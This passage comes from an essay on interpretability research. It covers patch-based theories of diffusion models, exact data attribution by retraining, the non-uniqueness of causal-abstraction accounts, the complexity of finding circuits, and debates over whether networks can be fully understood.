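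The simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white. The ideal model can produce only those two. With 3 × 3 patches, the constrained model can produce any of the many pictures in which each pixel has the majority colour of its own patch. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends the argument to models of discrete symbols and explains the effect by counting. There are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible black-and-white digit images but only 512 possible 3 × 3 patches, so a modest training set can cover the patches well.

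Kamb and Ganguli gave the same starting noise to the formula and to trained convolutional networks, then compared the pictures. On digits, clothing, CIFAR-10 and small pictures of faces, the median r² was between about 0.89 and 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. The formula also reproduced some of the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. Late in the process the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so the pixels of one leg don't depend on how many other legs there are.

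Kamb and Ganguli had to measure one thing in the trained network, the patch size at each stage, and put it into the formula, so they can't yet predict a picture from the recipe alone. Translation symmetry also failed for one architecture on the faces. That network could use the whole image at once and apparently did so to locate each pixel, which helps when eyes and mouths are always in about the same place. A formula with locality but no translation symmetry described it better.

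Attention is a more serious problem for the theory, because it connects distant parts of an image. For a network with attention trained on CIFAR-10, the median r² fell to 0.77. This is less impressive than it looks, because the formula for a model that only copies reached 0.48 on the same pictures. The network often seemed to turn the predicted mosaic into a recognisable object, but the theory doesn't explain how. The formula describes the best result training could reach, not the route to it, so *Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026) seems to go too far in suggesting that the formula in a sense solves the training dynamics exactly.

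### Removing examples and training again

Another way to explain a network's behavior is to identify the training examples that caused it. Data attribution does this by predicting how an output would change if certain examples had been missing. An experimenter can check the prediction by removing those examples and training again.

Give each training example a weight wᵢ, which is 1 if the example is included and 0 if it isn't, and let f(w) be the trained network's loss on some test image. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, use the approximation

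$$\hat f(w) = f(1,\dots,1) + \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}\,(w_i - 1)$$

Each derivative measures how the final loss would change if one example counted slightly more throughout training. The formula is old, but for neural networks people could previously only estimate the derivatives roughly. Ilyas and Engstrom calculate them exactly by working backwards through every step of the training run.

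The usual measure of success is the linear datamodeling score. The experimenter removes many random subsets of the same size, retrains the network after each removal, and compares the true losses with the predicted ones by rank:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

In this formula, n is the number of subsets and d is the difference between a subset's true and predicted ranks. If four retrained networks have true ranks 1, 2, 3, 4 and predicted ranks 1, 3, 2, 4, the score is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

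When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, their method's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the actual results, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For a language model with two billion weights that they fine-tuned on instructions, the correlation was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. The predictions were also about right in absolute terms, which a high rank correlation doesn't guarantee. They got worse as more data was removed, up to 20%, because the formula assumes that the effects of removing examples add up.

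These scores answer a narrower question than it may seem. Training the digit program twice on the same images gives two different networks, because the starting weights and the order of the images differ. For a prediction f̂, the average squared error over such runs is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \text{Var}(f)$$

and no method can reduce the second term by studying the data. Ilyas and Engstrom remove it by fixing the starting weights and the order. They predict what *this very run* would have produced without certain examples, whereas most earlier methods predict what would happen on average if someone reshuffled the data and retrained. The answers can differ a lot. Biderman and colleagues point out that examples seen late in training have more influence, so a picture of a frog in the last batch could matter a great deal to one network and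 hardly at all on average. They complain that researchers often confuse the two questions.

The method works only if small changes to the training data have smooth effects on the result, and many standard training procedures have to be modified to achieve this. The backward calculation takes three to five times as much computation as training the network, and it has to be repeated for each test image. Once it is done, predicting the effect of removing any training examples takes almost no computation.

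Ilyas and Engstrom predicted only losses, but in principle f could be any number computed from the trained network, including the strength of a particular circuit. Researchers could then look for the images that led to the neuron that detects a bar across the top of a digit, and test their answer by retraining without those images. Even a perfect list of the responsible images would not show what they had in common that made the neuron useful.

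## Is there one true account of a network, and is it short enough to grasp?

Anyone who wants to know which training examples produced a mechanism first needs a correct description of the mechanism, and a network can have several that pass the usual tests. Take a small network that reports whether exactly one of two switches is on. It has four hidden neurons, each with the value 0 or 1. P is 1 if at least one switch is on, Q if both are, U if only the first is, and V if only the second is. The network answers yes when

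$$(P - Q) + (U + V) > \tfrac12$$

The total is 2 if exactly one switch is on and 0 otherwise. Without U and V, the total is 1 or 0, so every answer is still right. The same is true if P and Q are removed instead. One researcher might report that the network checks that at least one switch is on and rules out both being on. Another might report that it detects two separate cases. Each researcher has found a circuit that gives every answer correctly on its own but fails if any of its neurons is removed.

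Swapping a value in the intact network shows that both reports are incomplete. Suppose only the first switch is on, and we set P to 0, its value when both switches are off. According to the first report, the answer should become no, but U keeps the total at 1 and the answer stays yes. So we could insist that the one true account is that the network does both things and adds the results. That account is easy to give here because the network has only four neurons and we chose their meanings ourselves.

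In a second paper from 2025, Méloux and colleagues searched small networks exhaustively and found many circuits and many algorithms that passed the same tests. Larger networks have far too many possibilities to search this way, so researchers usually either find a circuit first and then work out what it does, as in the study of names in GPT-2, or start with an algorithm and look for its variables, as in the study of prices in Alpaca. With either method, they can stop at the first account that passes without learning how many others would have.

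### Fitting any algorithm to any network

The search in Alpaca looked for a variable in a subspace, meaning certain weighted sums of a layer's values. The theory of causal abstraction, which justifies such tests, doesn't require weighted sums. It allows any reversible function φ that translates the layer's values, h, into a new list. The experimenter swaps some entries of that list and translates the result back:

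$$h_{\text{new}} = \phi^{-1}\big(\text{swap}(\phi(h_{\text{base}}),\, \phi(h_{\text{source}}))\big)$$

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if φ can be any reversible function, then under fairly mild assumptions every algorithm that solves a task fits every network that solves it. The main ones are that each layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart and that, for each possible answer, some setting of the layer produces it.

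φ can act as a lookup table. In the earlier example, one question had a price that was too low, the other had a price that was too high, and the account predicted a Yes after the swap. Each question produces distinct values in the layer, so φ can identify both. No real question produces the combination that the swap creates, so φ⁻¹ can map it to any values, including ones that make the network answer Yes. Doing this for every pair of questions makes all the account's predictions come true, but φ is then performing the computation that the account attributes to the network.

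Sutter and colleagues trained such functions to test whether they can be found in practice, as well as proved to exist. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, and had the models complete a sentence with the right name. Their account had one variable, which records whether the sentence repeats its two names in the same order. With a flexible φ, the account reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy (the share of swaps with the predicted result) on models with random weights. It also fitted, though less well, the trained models with 31 and 70 million weights, which never learned the task. The theorem doesn't cover these cases, because it assumes a network that can do the task.

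A flexible φ can also erase findings. In a small network that compares two pairs of inputs, the variables seemed easy to find in the first layer and hard to find in the third when the search was limited to subspaces. This difference disappeared with a more powerful φ.

### Which accounts can we rule out?

An obvious response is to go back to subspaces. One good reason to prefer them is that a neuron starts by taking a weighted sum, which makes information stored in subspaces easy for the next layer to use. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet found a variable stored in any other form in a large pretrained language model, although small networks trained to repeat sequences do store variables in other ways. It argues that the choice of permitted functions should depend on what we want from a computational explanation. That seems right,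 but it means we can't use the test to make that choice.

Subspaces can also give false results. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that makes verbs agree with singular and plural subjects. Suppose one of its neurons records the subject's gender, g, and has no effect on the output, while another value, n, controls the verb. With invented numbers, let g be −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman", and let n be −1 for both because both are singular. Suppose also that the model writes "are" whenever n is positive.

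Someone now claims that gender controls the verb, and that the sum g + n represents gender. The base sentence is about a man, so its sum is −4, and the source sentence is about a woman, so its sum is 2. The swap raises the base sentence's sum to 2 and keeps the difference n − g at 2, which gives g = 0 and n = 2. The model writes "are", as the claim predicts. The reverse swap gives n = −4, and the model writes "is".

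The model's ordinary outputs refute this claim, because it writes "is" after "the woman" when nobody intervenes. But they wouldn't refute an account that gets the ordinary outputs right and is wrong only about the steps. Swapping g and n separately would also expose the illusion, as it did with the three-neuron network above, but in a real model nobody knows in advance which two directions to separate. Sutter and colleagues report that a standard search, using functions only slightly more flexible than usual, found such "parasite features" in language models doing grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

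Another response is to prefer the simplest account, or the simplest φ. In the largest Pythia model tested, subspaces fitted the account better as the model learned the task, while the most flexible φ fitted almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. This makes subspaces look more trustworthy. The 2025 paper expresses the same intuition but acknowledges that it can't justify it formally. It offers no principled way to decide how much extra accuracy would justify a more complicated φ.

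Simplicity is hard to apply to circuits too. If neuron A can do a job alone, and B and C can do it together, then nothing can be removed from the circuit made of B and C, but A is a smaller circuit. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* shows that a circuit can pass all the formal tests that Wang and colleagues used for the GPT-2 circuit and still contain a smaller circuit that also passes.

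The most useful check is a distribution shift. The flexible φ worked on new sentences as long as they used familiar names. When the training and test sentences had no names in common, it mostly failed, as a lookup table would. An ordinary held-out test had not revealed this problem. The random version of Alpaca failed in much the same way when the price ranges changed. A shift can't prove that an account that passes is the only one, but it rules out many bad ones with little effort.

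### Realists and instrumentalists

Philosophers of science have long disagreed about whether a successful theory describes things that really exist. Realists think it generally does, at least approximately. Instrumentalists think a theory only needs to predict what we can observe. Both positions now have defenders in research on networks.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi are realists. They think a network that generalises contains exactly one explanation of its own behaviour, which they call its ur-explanation. They consider an account explanatorily faithful to the extent that it matches this ur-explanation, with the right values at every layer.

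One argument that researchers can find the ur-explanation adapts the philosopher Hilary Putnam's "no miracles" argument. Physicists' theories make accurate new predictions, which would be a miracle if the theories were far from true. Similarly, a network's success on new data suggests that its internal values correspond to something in the world. If an account predicts those values layer by layer, and the values respond to interventions as representations should, it would be an odd coincidence if the account were badly wrong.

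The card-shuffling networks are a difficult case for this argument. The coset account correctly predicted how they would react to several interventions, but networks that could not have been using cosets reacted in almost the same way. A realist can fairly reply that the account didn't predict every layer and that closer study produced a better one. But there is also a problem with the definition. An account in terms of angles and cosines doesn't give values for 512 neurons, so someone has to translate between them, and the work on φ shows how much a translation can hide. The definition needs to limit which translations are allowed, because otherwise "the network's own steps" doesn't refer to a unique set of steps.

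Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that no single explanation is best for every purpose. They cite Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one can interpret a network only at a chosen scale of precision, and add that one must also choose how to measure precision. There could still be a unique ur-explanation if the various accounts describe it in more or less detail. The clock and the pizza, for example, are different algorithms at one level of detail and versions of the same algorithm at another. So two researchers' accounts don't necessarily conflict just because they differ.

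Li and colleagues, who forecast how networks would judge badly nested brackets, call their aim instrumentalist. They treat the nesting structure as part of *their* model of the network, which is good enough if its forecasts are correct. They point out that geneticists learn a lot from correlations, such as the one between red hair and tolerance of painkillers. Interventions can also mislead geneticists. A common gene-editing method can trigger a tumour-suppressing protein, so the cells that survive tend to be ones in which that protein is faulty. An experimenter may then be studying the fault instead of the edited gene.

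Their own results include a difficult case for instrumentalism. Some attention heads were a good sign that a network would follow the nesting rule, yet the networks followed it *more* when the experimenters flattened all attention. The account worked for forecasting but was a bad guide to changing the network. An engineer who relied on it and disabled those heads to make a network less strict about nesting might well make it stricter.

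An instrumentalist can reasonably answer that the effect of disabling a head is also observable, so a good account should predict that too. But this removes much of the difference between the two positions, because an account that predicts outputs, internal values and the effects of interventions, on familiar and unfamiliar inputs, meets nearly every condition a realist could check. In physics, the two sides can still argue about whether unobservable particles exist, but we can read every number in a network, so the remaining dispute is over whether one way of grouping the numbers deserves to be called the network's own. For most practical purposes, it matters more which of an account's predictions have proved correct.

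### Tic-tac-toe and Go

A unique and faithful account might still be too long for anyone to follow. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, that would rule this out. In its strong form, the conjecture is that humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of a certain class of intelligences, and in its weak form, that they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave the class undefined and don't argue that the conjecture is true. But they argue that research on mechanisms needs at least the weak form, because otherwise researchers would eventually run into concepts they could not learn.

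Lillicrap and Kording give a reason for doubt, using two board games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows just three rules can't be beaten. Nobody knows a comparable set of rules for Go. If a plausible game has about 800 moves with 100 options for each, there are

$$100^{800} = 10^{1600}$$

plausible games, and a piece of advice that ruled out half of them would leave about 10¹⁵⁹⁹·⁷. People have written books of Go advice for a long time without coming close to a full method. Lillicrap and Kording think that the useful rules have a long tail, so that after any short list the remaining rules still contain much of what a strong player knows.

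They expect recognising objects to be similar, because many facts about the world don't follow from other facts. People know, for example, that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them, and that a famous song is about red ones. In 2019, researchers could not easily compress networks trained on ImageNet's photographs below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and even the compressed versions were unreadable.

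A game can have a huge number of positions and still have a short solution. In Nim, players take turns removing objects from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. A hundred heaps of up to a million objects allow about 10⁶⁰⁰ positions, yet the winning method fits in a sentence: write the heap sizes in binary and always leave an even number of 1s in every column. So the number of possible games is weaker evidence than it seems for the claim that Go has no short solution. That claim depends on the long failure to find one.

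In a sense, perfect play at Go has a short description. A programmer could write a page of code that searches every possible continuation and works backwards, assuming that both players choose their best moves, but no computer could finish running it. Similarly, a few pages of code and a list of random starting numbers are enough to recreate a Go network that learned only by playing against itself. Nobody has a description that is short, quick to use, and also explains to a person why a move is good. The compressibility argument is most convincing when it is about descriptions of this kind.

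### How hard is it to find the smallest circuit?

Even if a short account exists, finding it may take too long. The digit network has 30 hidden neurons, so a computer could try all 2³⁰ (about a billion) ways to choose which ones to keep. The modular addition network has 512 neurons, which give about 10¹⁵⁴ choices, far too many to try.

Cleverer searches avoid trying everything, but *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves limits on how much they can help. In one version of the problem, we have a plain layered network, one input and a number u, and want a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the network's answer by itself. This problem is NP-complete, even for networks with few layers. We can check a proposed circuit quickly by running it, but unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no quick method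 finds such a circuit in every case, or even guarantees one within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest.

If the circuit has to work on every input, the problem belongs to a class thought to be harder still, because even checking a proposed circuit could mean trying every input. Adolfi and colleagues think this helps explain why circuits that look faithful on test data often fail on other inputs. Counting the circuits that work is also intractable, so in general we can't expect to find out how many competing accounts there are.

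Some related problems are easy. One is to find the neurons that respond strongly to every example in one set and weakly to every example in another. Finding neurons that respond to a concept therefore takes much less computation than finding the smallest set that produces an answer. Another easy problem is to find a circuit that works, together with one neuron whose removal breaks it. We can remove neurons one by one until the answer changes. The last neuron removed is the one that breaks the circuit, and the circuit is whatever was left just before we removed it. It may contain hundreds of neurons that do nothing useful, but we know at least one that matters.

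These results are about the worst case, and trained networks may have structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues say the evidence so far is against this, since existing methods often disagree and find circuits that aren't faithful. They recommend looking for less demanding kinds of circuit and finding out which properties of real networks could make the hard problems manageable.

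### A terabyte and a paragraph

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind is, by the paper's estimate, about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. The explanation would have to be at least a billion times smaller than the weights. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that if such compression were possible, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model in the first place. A summary would also leave out the unusual cases for which no simple rule works, and those are often the dangerous ones.

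The first part of this argument fits the modular addition network, which a one-line formula can replace. But few people expect a paragraph to explain everything a language model does. An account could be as long as an encyclopedia, and a reader with a particular question would need only a few entries. A few entries are enough only if the entries are fairly independent, and the neuron counts in the Gemma models don't settle whether they are.

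Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record. In 2023 a team at Google DeepMind spent months studying how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, did one task. The group of neurons they found became less effective when the format of the questions changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages, and in March 2025 DeepMind said it was giving research on them lower priority. Hendrycks and Hiscott judge the returns to have been "roughly nonexistent". That judgment was harsh in 2025, and it is harder to defend now that researchers have used an account of how a model handles line breaks to find an input that fooled it.

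Their alternative is to start with patterns across many neurons, as meteorologists study pressure and fronts without following each molecule. Hendrycks helped develop a method of this kind, so he isn't a neutral judge of it. Lillicrap and Kording also doubt the comparison with physics. A few numbers can describe a gas because its molecules are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas each cell in a brain may be unique and shaped by everything since birth. The weights of a trained network are similar to brain cells in this respect. High-level patterns might still help people steer a model or notice when it is being dishonest, even if they don't explain how it works.

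The case for full reverse engineering is that engineers who knew every mechanism in a model could hope to predict its behaviour in situations nobody had thought to test. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in April 2025 for more research on mechanisms and hoped for something like an MRI scanner for AI within five to ten years. Hendrycks and Hiscott reply that the comparison suits their own approach better, because an MRI scan shows which areas of a brain are active but can't trace a thought from neuron to neuron. Cammarata's claim that most neurons have one main job gives full reverse engineering some new support, but identifying those jobs is only the first step towards a complete account.

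Neel Nanda, who led the study of modular addition, and his colleagues at DeepMind now favour a "pragmatic" programme. They choose a task, such as detecting a planted behaviour, and judge each method by whether it helps. The great advantage is that a method can visibly fail, as sparse autoencoders did at detecting harmful intent. The weakness is that someone has to choose the tasks and know the right answers, while the most worrying behaviour may be something nobody has thought of. A method may also succeed at a task by relying on a correlation that later breaks. Still, if a method can't beat a simple baseline on tasks with known answers, we have little reason to trust it on other tasks. A supporter of full reverse engineering could use the same tasks to check progress, so the two programmes disagree mainly about where to put effort and how soon to expect results.

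### Understanding that people can't share

Lillicrap and Kording mention that humans may never understand some networks but that a superhuman AI might. ARC wants to build explanations that only an algorithm has to use, and humans might not be able to understand these either.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two kinds of concept that a machine might have and people lack. Some are unfamiliar, but a person could learn them with effort and a good explanation. Others, which they call alien concepts, have no workable translation into human terms. They hope that few alien concepts matter. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other, and they suggest that explanation may be universal in a similar way.

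We can already imitate any network by doing its arithmetic, but that doesn't meet de Regt's standard for understanding, which is foreseeing the result without the full calculation. External memory and more time would help a reader with an account that is merely long, but perhaps not with one whose basic terms mean nothing to them.

Suppose an AI system could reliably answer questions about a network, including what would happen if someone changed a part of it. On de Regt's view, intelligibility depends on the user's skills, so an account of the network could be intelligible to the system but not to us. We would be like sailors who use excellent tide tables without knowing what causes the tides. We could check a sample of the answers by running or altering the network, and we might have good reasons to rely on the rest, but we would understand why the system was trustworthy better than we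 understood the network.

Perhaps no single engineer understands every part of an airliner, but someone understands each part, and these people can explain enough to one another to make the parts work together. A very long account of a network could be divided among many people in the same way. But if the account depended on alien concepts, there would be parts that nobody could explain to the others, and adding more people would not help.
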